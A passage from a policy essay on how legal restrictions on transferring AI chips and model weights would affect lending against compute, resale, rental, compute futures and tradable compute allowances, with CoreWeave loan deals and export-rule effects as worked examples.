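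The original owners could also have differed, for instance if officials gave full ownership to the better farmers. To test for this, the study compared plots whose first owners shared a family name. It also used the owners' birth years. Younger children received their land later, which left officials less time to convert it before 1934, and birth year should not otherwise affect how people use the land a century later. Fully owned land was still used more heavily.

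In a later version of the study, presented in 2024, Dippel and colleagues report that fully owned plots are 13 percent more likely than neighbouring plots without full ownership to have buildings or other lasting construction, and that they have 35 percent more land in cultivation. The 13 percent figure does not measure the price of the land or what a lender would recover from it. It is also less secure than the cultivation result. In an October 2020 draft, the difference in the share of developed land within the two-mile squares was under 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, while the difference in cultivation was clear.

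The estimate of lost land value is rougher because trust land has no market price. Dippel and colleagues combined their results on land use with tax assessments of land near reservations, and concluded that full ownership would add $973 to $4,765 an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a 160-acre plot.

Lack of credit explains some of the difference. Where more banks opened around a reservation, the gap between the two kinds of plot grew, as one would expect if only full owners could borrow from them. Native Americans also have by far the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the United States, perhaps because a lender can repossess a mobile home but not a house built on trust land. Data-centre companies could similarly respond to a restriction on chips by spending more on equipment that their lenders could still sell.

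A summary on VoxEU attributes about as much of the difference to divided ownership as to credit. Heirs who cannot sell or mortgage a plot have to share it, and the average trust plot now has 13 claimants. One 40-acre plot had 439 claimants, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. A company's cluster does not pass to a growing number of heirs, so this part of the difference has little relevance to chips.

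Trust owners also find it harder to combine small plots into large farms. For land this is purely a loss of efficiency, whereas a limit on concentration is meant to stop the largest holders from combining clusters. The gap in development seen in 2012 had opened entirely since 1974. No chip lasts that long, so a restriction on chips would do its damage by making each new generation harder to finance. The 13 percent figure can't be used to estimate that damage, especially under a rule that lets lenders sell to approved buyers.

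### Whether a lender can take model weights as collateral

A laboratory that keeps its weights private would normally protect them as a trade secret, information that has value because competitors don't have it. Ridley and Silnicki write that American lenders often take trade secrets as collateral, together with patents and copyrights. The lender protects its claim against other creditors by filing a short public notice. The loan agreement can also cover property the borrower acquires later, so a lender could have a claim on models the laboratory has not yet trained.

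Whether a laboratory could pledge weights that it may not sell would depend mostly on how Congress worded the restriction. Ridley and Silnicki describe a similar problem with applications for trade marks that a company plans to use but hasn't yet used. The law forbids the company to assign most of these applications before it uses the mark. A tribunal has treated some pledges of such applications as forbidden assignments and cancelled the resulting trade marks, so lenders usually leave the applications out of their collateral. Lenders would probably leave out weights too if a pledge could put the laboratory in breach of the law.

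Congress could avoid this by allowing developers to pledge model weights as collateral and requiring approval only when the lender wants to take or sell them. Nuclear law already lets the regulator permit mortgages on a plant, even though nobody may transfer the plant's licence without the regulator's consent.

A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company may forbid the company by contract from transferring the licence. American law has several rules on whether the company can still pledge the licence as collateral.

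| Provision | What it covers | Effect of a clause against assignment |
|---|---|---|
| UCC 9-406 | Mainly money that customers owe the borrower | The clause generally can't stop the borrower from pledging the money |
| UCC 9-407 | Leases of goods, such as chips | The clause can't prevent a pledge of the lease, but can still restrict handing the chips to someone else |
| UCC 9-408 | Licences and other intangible property | The lender gets a claim but can't use, sell or enforce the licence without the consent that the clause requires |
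| Bankruptcy Code 365(c) | Contracts of a bankrupt company | The other party can block an assignment if other law entitles it to refuse a new partner |

The first rule lets AI developers borrow without pledging their weights. They can instead pledge what customers owe them for using the model, and the lender can collect that money without receiving a copy of the weights.

Section 9-408 of the UCC gives the lender much weaker rights. Suppose a cloud company pledges its licence to run a developer's model and then defaults. The lender cannot run the model, sell the licence or demand to see the developer's trade secrets. It has a claim on the proceeds if the developer later agrees to a sale. The section also overrides some laws against assignment, within the same limits. But the UCC is state law, so a federal statute that clearly banned pledges of weights would prevail over it.

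Bankruptcy may not remove the obstacle. A bankrupt company can usually assign its contracts to a buyer despite clauses against it, but section 365(c) makes an exception where other law lets the other party refuse a new partner. Courts have applied the exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences, so the cloud company's licence might well be worthless to a buyer whom the developer rejects. Courts disagree on whether the bankrupt company may keep such a licence for its own use. The section covers contracts, so it would not prevent a bankrupt laboratory from selling weights that it owns outright, although a federal transfer restriction still could.

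Even without legal obstacles, weights are poor collateral. The borrower may keep a copy, and a bidder who inspects the weights before the sale may make one. Weights can also lose value faster than chips when newer models overtake them. If a model loses 10 percent of its value each month, a free sale on the earlier terms brings 73 percent of the model's value at default, and the restricted sale brings only 27 percent. Binding the weights to approved chips would help, because the lender could ask for control of the keys and cut off the borrower's copies, but a bank with that control could also switch off a laboratory's model over a missed payment.

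It is unclear whether anyone has lent against the weights of a frontier model. xAI's June 2025 debt may be a case. Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering* describes notes due in 2030, and the firm's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a loan with a first claim on the collateral. Lenders commonly take trade secrets as collateral, so xAI could have pledged the weights of its Grok models, but the word "secured" does not show which assets it pledged.

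## Who could still borrow to build frontier compute

In August 2023 CoreWeave, an American cloud company that had started out mining cryptocurrency, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. Later borrowers have largely copied the deal's structure, in which a special-purpose vehicle buys the chips, rents out their computing power and repays the loan from customers' payments. According to the journalists Chuang and Liu, most Asian chip loans work this way too, often with both the customer contracts and the chips as security.

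The market's biggest step since then came in March 2026, when a CoreWeave vehicle called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII arranged to borrow about $7.5 billion, rising to $8.5 billion once its equipment was running steadily. CoreWeave announced ratings of A3 from Moody's and A (low) from DBRS, the first investment-grade ratings for a loan of this kind. Investment grade means that rating agencies consider default unlikely, and debt rated below it is called junk. The loan matures in March 2032 and charges interest at either 2.25 percentage points above SOFR or a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent. It is non-recourse, so if the vehicle can't pay, the lenders can claim its assets but not CoreWeave's other assets.

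CoreWeave removed the customer's name from the contract it published. Press reports identify the customer as Meta, according to a newsletter analysis of CoreWeave's filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*).

Nvidia wants to make such loans much more common. In August 2026 it announced a $500 billion financing plan with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and other investors, which would use chips as collateral, much as lenders to airlines use aircraft. Nvidia says its most specialised chips can earn revenue for a decade. Bankers and fund managers told Reuters they doubted this, according to Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Nvidia had said that in some deals it would guarantee at most 25 percent of the chips' residual value (their value at the end of the loan). Three bankers outside the original group thought it might have to offer guarantees on every deal,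 or find customers with investment-grade ratings to cover the debt. Mike Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares, told a conference in September that nobody had been able to explain to him how fast the chips lose value.

### Loans that rest on a contract and loans that rest on resale

The lenders' doubts about the value of used chips matter less if a reliable customer has promised to pay for the chips until the loan is due, because the lender may never need to know that value. CoreWeave's four large chip loans of 2026 show how much lenders care about the customer.

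| Loan | Customers | Rating | Margin over the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, up to $8.5 billion | Reported as Meta | Investment grade | 2.25 points |
| May, $3.1 billion | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | Junk | 4.50 points |
| August, $2.6 billion | A varied group, with contracts shorter than the loan | Junk | 5.50 points |
| December, $4.35 billion | Meta | Investment grade | 3.00 points |

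Investors in the December loan were relying mainly on Meta's promise to pay, so CoreWeave's own credit has little to do with these margins. In late November, CoreWeave's ordinary bonds due in 2031 yielded 18 percent, and the price of insurance against its default implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. Investors still placed more than $10 billion of orders for the loan about a week later.

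The May and August loans had the same ratings, Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch. The May loan financed chips for two customers whose contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. In August the contracts averaged about three years and the loan ran for about five, so the vehicle would have to renew the contracts or find new customers. The lenders accepted this "renewal risk", as CoreWeave calls it, but charged one percentage point more than in May. Renewal risk probably explains only part of the increase, since the customers were different and lenders grew more nervous during the year. Even with Meta as the customer, the margin was three-quarters of a point higher in December than in March.

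A transfer restriction would hurt lenders most on loans like the one in August. Suppose a vehicle buys chips for $100 million, rents them out for three years and repays its loan in equal yearly amounts over five. When the rental contract ends, it still owes 40 percent of the loan. If the chips have lost 3 percent of their value each month, as assumed earlier, they are now worth $33.4 million. If the customer then leaves and the vehicle defaults, the lender has to sell the chips. Under the earlier assumptions about delays and discounts, the lender gets $28.3 million if the sale is unrestricted and $17.8 million if the regulator has to approve the buyer case by case.

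A cautious lender would limit the loan so that the sale could cover what was still owed. The most it would lend is therefore the sale proceeds divided by 0.4, the fraction of the loan still owed at the sale. The advance rate is this maximum loan as a share of the chips' cost, and the borrower has to find the rest.

| Design | Largest loan on $100 million of chips | Borrower's own money |
|---|---|---|
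| No restriction | $71 million | $29 million |
| Cap that excludes the largest buyers | $63 million | $37 million |
| List of eligible buyers, kept ready | $55 million | $45 million |
| Case-by-case approval | $44 million | $56 million |
| Outright ban on sale and rental by the lender | Nothing | $100 million |

A company with $1 billion of its own could thus buy about $3.4 billion of chips without a restriction but only $1.8 billion under case-by-case approval. These figures ignore interest, and a lender willing to take more risk would lend more. They also assume the lender can't rent the chips out while it waits.

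If the customer's contract covers the whole loan, the chips' resale value matters only if something else goes wrong. An earlier CoreWeave loan advanced 90 percent of the cost for one class of contract and 75 percent for another. According to Cape Fear Advisors, press reports linked the first class to Microsoft and the second to OpenAI. Resale value does not easily explain the difference, because chips used for either customer would sell for about the same.

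But even a contract with Meta doesn't fully protect the lender. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power. If CoreWeave went bankrupt and its engineers left, the lender would have to bring in another cloud company to run the chips for Meta. A broad transfer restriction could treat that as a transfer of control and require approval, and Meta's payments would stop in the meantime. Legislators could safely exempt a change of operator if the user stays the same and the new operator isn't one of the largest holders.

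A bigger difficulty is that a serious limit on concentration would have to count rented chips toward the user's total, which could bar Meta from signing the contract in the first place. CoreWeave would then lose the customer whose promise to pay gets it its cheapest loans. Small cloud companies depend on contracts with very large customers for cheap credit, so a cap on those customers would also limit how much the cloud companies can borrow.

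### Firms with cash and firms with collateral

A restriction on resale costs little to a company that pays for chips from its profits, because it has no lender to satisfy and can run the chips until they are worthless. A company that has to borrow against the chips needs much more of its own money under the same rule. A restriction meant to limit concentration of power could therefore favour the companies that already hold the most compute.

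CoreWeave is an example of the second kind. It spent $30.65 billion on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026, and its total debt is about $42.7 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026). Analysts expect it to spend about $46 billion next year and use up more than $27 billion in cash, so outside investors would have to provide most of what it spends. The range of interest rates first discussed for the Meta loan went up to 7.5 percent. If CoreWeave had to borrow $4.35 billion at 18 percent instead, as its bonds yielded in November, it would pay over $450 million more in interest each year.

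The largest owners no longer fit the first kind neatly. Most of the hyperscalers now invest more than their operations bring in, so they need outside money too. But a bank that lends to Google expects to be repaid from Google's advertising and cloud revenue, so it won't lend much less if used TPUs become harder to sell. Other large holders do borrow through chip-backed vehicles. NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta* lists SpaceX among the companies that increasingly borrow this way, even though SpaceX owns one of the world's largest stocks of chips. The dividing line is therefore whether a company can borrow on its general credit, which only roughly follows size.

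Case-by-case approval could raise the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute from 71 percent to about 78 percent by the time the total stock doubles. This estimate assumes that the hyperscalers would have kept their 71 percent without a restriction, that approval cuts what all other owners can buy to 53 percent of what they would have bought, in line with the figures above, and that the hyperscalers buy the chips the others can't afford. It is close to the worst case, because many of the other owners do not borrow against chips and some have contracts that would still support a loan. Even so, seven points is nearly as much as the hyperscalers gained between early 2024 and the end of 2025.

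A cap could also help smaller companies, because an eligible buyer gains when a lender sells chips at a 30 percent discount. If a slump bankrupted several cloud companies at once, the hyperscalers would probably buy their clusters in a free market, since they would have the most money. A cap would keep the hyperscalers out and let smaller companies buy cheaply. This argument is strongest for newcomers that have raised money by selling shares. A newcomer that needs a loan gains from the lower price but loses from the lower advance rate. With $29 million of its own, it could buy $100 million of new chips in a free market, but only about $52 million of them under case-by-case approval. Used chips would therefore have to cost roughly half as much as in a free market before it could own as many.

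CoreWeave rents chips to customers including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so its growth does not necessarily spread the use of frontier compute to small companies. If CoreWeave could no longer borrow, Meta might buy the chips it now rents, which would change who owns them but barely change who uses them. OpenAI would lose more, because without cloud companies like CoreWeave it would depend more on Microsoft and other large companies that develop competing models.

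### Two Asian loans after the November rule

The export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives some evidence of how lenders respond when chips suddenly need a government licence. Two borrowers are especially useful examples because different parts of the rule affect them. Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, needs American chips but, according to press reports, has only American customers, so its main problem is the new licence for shipments to Indonesia. GMI Cloud, an American company, wants to put chips in Thailand for the Chinese company Tencent, so its main problem is probably the rule on remote access.

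In September, Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion at 3.3 percentage points above the SOFR benchmark rate. Citigroup and four other banks provided the loan and planned to sell parts of it to more banks. By early December that sale had stalled and Zankore had not drawn any of the loan, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The lenders were asking whether anyone could lawfully ship the chips to Indonesia and what would happen if the US government delayed, refused or withdrew a licence.

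The banks had meant to finish selling the loan by the end of October, more than two weeks before BIS announced the November rule, so the rule can't be the only cause of the delay. Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* reports two other obstacles. Nvidia had agreed to rent up to 100 megawatts of unsold computing power for six years but had not settled the terms, and Zankore had not approved the financial model the banks needed. Under the new rule, the lead banks also need clearance from BIS before they can resume work.

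GMI Cloud had not yet signed a loan for the Thai site and was seeking $300 million from banks and private credit funds, at a yield in the low teens, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia partner GMI Cloud seeks US$300 million loan to buy chips*. After the rule came out, at least one fund decided not to take part, as NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports. Lenders had already foreseen the risk of US restrictions, and a draft of the terms would make GMI Cloud repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a list of restricted companies, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. Repayment would then fall due just as GMI Cloud lost Tencent, the customer whose payments were supposed to fund it.

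Other loans ran into the same trouble. Banks stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy chips for the Chinese company ByteDance to use in Malaysia, and some bankers privately called the deal dead (The Straits Times, *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*). One bank also declined to join a $372 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba.

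Lenders are still financing data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. Companies there borrowed $36.9 billion for them between January and 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025, but most of that lending came before the rule, and much of it paid for buildings rather than chips. Manoj Purush, a lawyer in Singapore, expects lenders to require a US licence before they release money for chips. An operator that can't get a licence may still owe money for electricity, construction and interest.

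Aolani's delay mostly hurts a company serving Chinese customers, as the rule intends. Zankore's delay is more worrying for a limit on concentration, because its American customers gave nobody a reason to object. Bankers' main complaint was that they didn't know how officials would decide on licences. A limit with a published threshold, far above what a company of Zankore's size could reach, would avoid most of that uncertainty. Still, correcting a rule may not quickly undo the damage. Analysts at the rating agency S&P wrote that lenders would probably stay more cautious even if BIS reversed the rule the next day.

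### Letting a lender hold a claim but not the chips

Lawmakers in other fields have also wanted companies to be able to borrow against an asset without letting a lender decide who controls it. Under section 50.81 of its rules, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission consents in advance to mortgages and other liens on licensed plants, so the owner needn't apply for each one. If the owner defaults, the lender may not take possession until the commission gives it a licence or transfers the owner's licence to it. The same rule applies to a court-appointed receiver and to anyone who buys the plant at a foreclosure sale, so a lender can't avoid it by having someone else take possession.

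The same rule would work for chips if the regulator acted quickly. A reactor can operate for decades and loses little value during a year of review, but chips that lose 3 percent of their value each month lose 31 percent in a year. Congress could give the regulator 30 days to object to a new holder, and let the old operator or a licensed replacement keep the chips running in the meantime.

In broadcasting, by contrast, the FCC has long refused to let lenders take a licence as collateral, because foreclosure could put someone in charge of a station without its consent. Since the 1990s it has let lenders hold a claim on the proceeds of a sale it approves. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled in the bankruptcy of Tracy Broadcasting, a radio company, that such a claim can hold even if the sale happens after the bankruptcy begins.

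A claim on the sale proceeds suits model weights better than a lien that lets the lender take the weights, because the lender never needs a copy. But someone has to agree to sell. An owner who owes more than the asset is worth gets nothing from the sale and has little reason to help, so the lender may need a court to force one. If the asset is chips, a long dispute over the sale would be expensive.

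Lenders could avoid some of the delay by arranging buyers in advance. The lender would name two or three companies willing to take over the cluster after a default, and the regulator would approve them when the loan is made. If this made the wait as short as it would be with a list kept ready, the advance rate in the example above would rise from 44 to 55 percent. The regulator would still have to check at the time of the default that the buyer had not grown past the cap. Standby buyers would also want a fee, and they might be least able to buy in a slump, when many borrowers default at once.

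With Fennell's put option, the lender could make a public body buy the chips if nobody eligible offered enough. On the earlier figures, the public body could pay about $71 million for chips worth $100 million and roughly break even if it found a tenant after two months and an approved buyer after nine. If rents collapsed, taxpayers would bear the loss. A general slump could also leave the government with many chips, so the law would have to require it to rent them out in small lots and sell them by a fixed date.

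The chipmaker can also support the loan, and some lenders already rely on such support. For GMI Cloud's loan in Taiwan, Nvidia agreed to rent whatever computing power GMI Cloud couldn't sell, at a set price for up to six years, in return for half of the revenue from renting to other AI companies. About a dozen banks offered more than twice the NT$13.9 billion ($436 million) that GMI Cloud wanted, at about 3.43 percent interest, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達為合約收入托底 GMI Cloud算力融資案 超額認購逾一倍達約300億元*. GMI Cloud was offering a yield in the low teens for its Thai project. Nvidia's support probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the loans also differ in currency, customer and country.

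A transfer restriction would make such support more expensive. Suppose Nvidia guarantees that chips bought for $100 million will bring at least $25 million after five years. If the chips lose 3 percent of their value each month, they will be worth $16.1 million by then. An unrestricted sale would bring $13.6 million, and Nvidia would pay the remaining $11.4 million. If the sale had to wait nine months for approval and the chips sold at a 30 percent discount, it would bring $8.6 million and Nvidia would pay $16.4 million. Nvidia would presumably charge borrowers more for guarantees or offer fewer of them.

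A guarantee is also only as reliable as the company behind it. S&P has said it may lower Nvidia's AA rating over the company's management and governance, and a downgrade would weaken the loans that depend on Nvidia's promises. If demand for AI fell sharply, Nvidia would lose sales just as its guarantees came due. Its promises to rent unsold computing power could also make it one of the largest users of frontier compute, and a cap that counted rented chips might forbid it to keep them. Even in good years, Nvidia decides which cloud companies get its support, and therefore which can borrow cheaply to buy its chips.

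## Resale, rental and other legitimate trade

Companies also sell and rent out chips for ordinary business reasons, not only after a loan default. A cloud company may sell its old chips when it replaces them, a start-up may rent out spare computing power after a training run, and a developer may put its model in another company's data centre to reach more customers. A restriction aimed at the largest laboratories would also cover many of these deals unless legislators exempted them.

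### Used chips and spare capacity

Compute Exchange, a New York company that had until then mainly helped customers reserve computing power, opened a marketplace for used chips in July 2026 (Compute Exchange, 2026). Start-ups, cloud companies and other businesses are mostly asking for Nvidia's H100 and the older A100. Buyers can have the chips tested before they pay. Requests, which are not confirmed sales, have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the used-chip market's size.

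The rental market is much larger. Ornn finds spare chips in data centres for start-ups that want them briefly, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. Compute Exchange lets customers resell capacity they have reserved, in effect subletting it.

The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), cites an estimate by the economist Federico Bandi in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Bandi calculates that the chips installed at the end of 2025 provide computing power worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The lower figure roughly matches the $438 billion that 20 million H100s would bring in if rented all year at $2.50 an hour. The estimate covers all computing power, including what Google uses itself, so the trade between companies must be smaller.

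GPU rental prices rose in 2026 after falling for years. An H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January and between $2 and $3 in August, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). The newer B200 went from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. By October the investment firm a16z, using Ornn's data, put the increase since January at 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A16z's crypto fund has invested in Ornn, so a16z has some interest in an active market. The two sets of figures are two months apart and may also cover different deals, because buyers and sellers agree most prices in private.

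If resale prices followed rents, the earlier assumption that chips lose 3 percent of their value each month was too pessimistic for 2026. An owner waiting for permission to sell would have lost little on the price, but would still have lost the rent, which was higher than before.

### Contracts on the price of computing power

A future is a contract that fixes a price today for a later date. Suppose a start-up will need 1,000 H100s next June and buys futures on June's rent at $2.50 an hour per chip. If the rent rises to $3, the start-up pays its cloud company $3 and gets the 50-cent difference from the seller of the futures, or $360,000 over the month. Such a contract is cash-settled, meaning that the parties exchange only money, not chips or access to them.

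The exchange operator CME Group (2026) planned to launch two compute futures on 5 October, one for a month's rent of an H100 and the other for a month's rent of a B200. It missed that date because the CFTC extended its review by at least 60 days, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*. A smaller European venue launched compute futures before CME.

| Exchange | Index that sets the final price | Position in early December 2026 |
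|---|---|---|
| PM MTF, Cyprus | Compute Desk (H100, H200, B200 and B300) | Trading since 3 December |
| CME Group | Silicon Data (H100 and B200) | CFTC review runs to 8 January 2027 |
| Intercontinental Exchange | Ornn | Waiting for approval |
| Nodal Exchange | Compute Desk | Waiting for approval |

The European contracts are cash-settled and open only to professional traders, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026), a release from the company that supplies the venue's technology. The company reported that it had not yet earned any share of the contracts' trading fees. Traders could already take positions on Injective's index of rental prices for five Nvidia chips, launched in October, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Injective launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals*.

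A transfer restriction has no reason to cover cash-settled compute futures, because buying them gives a laboratory no control of any chips. It has more reason to cover contracts that end in the delivery of computing power, because a laboratory could collect them for months and then take delivery of more chips than any regulator would have let it rent at once. Compute Desk has raised money to develop the technology for such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). The CFTC has asked whether compute futures need position limits, which cap how many contracts one trader may hold. Its aim is to prevent price manipulation, but for contracts with delivery the limits would also cap how much computing power a trader could gather.

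Cash-settled futures could still become less reliable if the restriction reduced the number of rentals, because each supplier would have more influence over the indexes. The indexes depend on real deals and on prices that cloud companies post, and the CFTC already worries that a large supplier could move an index by changing its posted price or holding back chips. The futures also couldn't protect a lender against every loss from a restriction. They would pay out if rents fell everywhere, but not if one cluster sold cheaply because few companies were allowed to buy it.

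### Copies of weights in other companies' hands

Private model weights have no comparable market, because developers decide deal by deal who may have a copy. Cloud companies that host models and partners that license them need the weights. Outside researchers sometimes need them too, for example to look for hidden behaviour that they can't find by prompting the model.

A rule that counted every copy on someone else's machines as a transfer would require approval whenever a developer moved into a new data centre. It would also make outside checks harder, and Marciniak counts opaque decisions without effective review among the dangerous conditions. Several competing hosts are better for dispersal than one, since a developer with a single host depends on that company to stay in business. Apart from exclusive contracts, deals matter for concentration of power only if they let a very large holder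 use the model for its own purposes.

### What idle chips cost

Suppose a drug company owns 1,000 H100s and has finished the project it bought them for. Each chip costs 50 cents an hour to run. A start-up could earn $3 an hour from each chip, so using them would create a gain of $2.50 per chip per hour, or $21.9 million a year for the whole cluster. At a rent of $2.50 an hour per chip, the drug company would get four-fifths of the gain and the start-up the rest.

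If the law allows neither sale nor rental, the chips sit idle and nobody gets the $21.9 million. If it allows rentals of up to 90 days, and the drug company needs two weeks to find and set up each new customer, the chips run for 90 days out of every 104. The gain is then about $19 million, or 87 percent of the original. It would be smaller if the start-up hesitated to build a business on chips it might lose after three months.

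If 200,000 H100s, or one percent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, sat idle in the same way, the loss would be about $4.4 billion a year.

But if the largest laboratory can earn $3.50 an hour from each chip, it can offer the drug company more rent than the start-up can afford. If 200 owners each rented it 1,000 chips, it would control 200,000 chips without buying any. Allowing rental while banning sales therefore restores most of the gain from trade, but it also makes it possible again for one laboratory to concentrate compute.

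Barring only the laboratory would cost much less than barring everyone, which would eliminate the whole gain. The gain would fall from $3 per hour with the laboratory as the customer to $2.50 with the start-up, a loss of one sixth. This holds only if another customer exists. The loss could be much larger in a slump, or for a cluster so big that only a few companies could use it.

The restriction would also reward cheating. The start-up could rent the chips at $2.50 and secretly pass them on to the laboratory for up to $3.50, making up to twice as much as it would by using them. China's black market shows how large such rewards can become. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that prices of five-year-old A100 servers there tripled, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Those buyers had few lawful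 alternatives, whereas a laboratory at its limit would still have all the chips it already controlled.

### Tradable compute allowances

A government could ration the use of compute and let companies trade their rations, instead of restricting transfers. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, modelled on pollution permits. They want to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete with the largest developers. Their scheme covers only inference, which means running finished models for customers, because they fear that a cap on training would damage research.

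Each year a public body would give every large company free allowances for electric power:

$$A = O \times B \times C$$

Here *O* is the company's output, measured in computing operations, *B* is the benchmark for power per operation, and *C* is an adjustment that is normally 1. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 0.9, so each gets 90 allowances. The more efficient company needs 0.8 allowances per unit, so it uses 80 and can sell 10. The other needs 1.2 per unit, so it has to buy 30 or cut its computing to 75 units. Companies could also save allowances for later years.

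Bornstein and Bedi then model how much computing a company chooses. More computing reduces the model's errors, which they write as *x*<sup>−*k*</sup> for *x* operations, but each operation costs *a*. Without allowances, the best choice is

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

If the right to perform one operation sells for *b*, using it costs the company *a* + *b*, because the company gives up a sale or has to make a purchase. The best choice becomes

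$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}$$

This is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and both costs are 0.01, computing falls 29 percent, from 10 units to about 7.1.

The result is correct but less informative than it may seem. A tax of *b* per operation would reduce computing by the same amount. Bornstein and Bedi model one company that takes the price of allowances as given, so they don't work out what the price would be when many companies trade. The modeled company also has no competitors, so it has no reason to buy allowances just to keep them from others.

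They warn that a handful of companies could gain "unmitigated power over the rest of society", but they don't analyse who would end up with the allowances or set a limit on how many one company may hold. They only suggest that the public body could use a lower *C* to penalise "monopolistic actions".

Trade could concentrate the allowances quickly. Suppose the largest company has 40 of 100 allowances, the next has 30 and five small ones have 6 each. If the small companies sell all of theirs to the largest, the HHI rises from 2,680 to 5,800, even though the number of allowances stays the same. The small companies gain the income that Bornstein and Bedi want for them, but they give up their right to run models at scale. The free distribution also favours large companies because it is based on output. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal shares because they say a company like OpenAI would have to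 turn users away.

A cap on holdings, like the one on Alaskan fishing quota, would fix much of this. But the scheme would still not cover training, so a company could build the world's largest training cluster without an allowance.

### Exceptions for ordinary trade

A size threshold would exempt the most trade with the least paperwork. If the law applied only to those with at least 200,000 H100-equivalents, a drug company or start-up below that size could buy, sell and rent chips freely. But a laboratory could evade the threshold by setting up ten affiliates with 30,000 chips each. The law would therefore have to add together the chips of all companies with the same ultimate owner, plus any chips whose use those companies direct by contract.

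Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that export control experts see the same problem in cloud computing. If a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the threshold may have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details and usage patterns across many accounts, and most of the people they monitored would be ordinary researchers and businesses. A limit on concentration could avoid some of this because the largest laboratories are well known. A regulator could require each one to declare its total compute, then check that figure against the laboratory's payments, without lowering the threshold for everyone else.

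Some of the same experts discussed stricter rules for the newest chips and looser ones for older hardware. That would free most of the used-chip trade, but a laboratory could then build up a huge stock of older chips. Counting all chips toward one total, measured in H100-equivalents, would prevent this.

Hosting and research suit a general licence. The regulator publishes this permission in advance for a whole class of deals, so nobody has to apply. Companies might disguise a sale as hosting by signing a side agreement that lets the host use the model in its own products. The regulator should therefore treat all agreements between the same two groups of companies as one deal, and count a model as the host's if any agreement lets the host use it for itself.

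The United States has already attached similar conditions to individual licences. Under its January 2026 policy on selling Nvidia's H200 to China, exporters must identify the users and restrict resale. The policy also caps total shipments to China at half of those to American users. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit these conditions once the chips are in China. A domestic regulator could inspect chips that stay in the country.

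A law could easily exempt short rentals, but a laboratory could abuse the exemption by renewing a 90-day contract four times a year. Averaging the number of rented chips over the past twelve months would catch the renewals. But a laboratory that rented 400,000 chips for 90 days and none for the rest of the year would average only about 98,600, even though it could have trained a very large model in that time. The law would also need to limit the number of chips rented at once.

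Automatic approval would let a small buyer complete a purchase as soon as it had reported its total holding. A larger company could exploit this by having a small company buy chips and then taking it over. A change-of-control clause would prevent this if the regulator added the small company's chips to the new owner's total before the takeover. A large laboratory could also pay for a start-up's chips in return for the right to use them. Those chips should count toward the laboratory's total from the beginning.

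A deadline for decisions would help with larger deals. Waiting 30 days for approval would cost the drug company and the start-up $1.8 million, compared with $16.4 million for nine months. But if deals were approved automatically when the regulator missed the deadline, a laboratory could cause a delay by filing dozens of applications at once or leaving out important documents. The regulator could treat all applications from one group of companies within a year as a single deal, and count the days only once the file was complete. Limiting automatic approval to buyers far below the cap would be safer still. Otherwise, a regulator as short of staff as BIS might let the largest laboratory buy a cluster without reading its application.

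## Liability of holders who cannot sell

Even with these exceptions, some holders will want to sell a cluster or a model but have no permitted buyer. If the law makes them pay for the harm the asset causes, being unable to sell it gives them a reason to look after it.

Suppose a laboratory finds a security weakness in its cluster that is expected to let intruders cause $10 million of harm to others in each of the next five years. Repairing it would cost $15 million. If the laboratory plans to sell the cluster after a year, the repair saves it only $10 million in damages, so it may not make the repair. If it has to keep the cluster, the repair saves it $50 million. But buyers who noticed the weakness would pay $40 million less for the cluster, so a laboratory that planned to sell would do better to repair it first. A ban on selling therefore makes owners more careful mainly where buyers overlook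 a danger or expect never to pay for the harm.

The ban also leaves assets with holders who can't look after them. A laboratory that is running out of money may dismiss the people who guard its weights. The company best able to protect the weights could be a rich competitor, but a limit on concentration is most likely to exclude that buyer.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause
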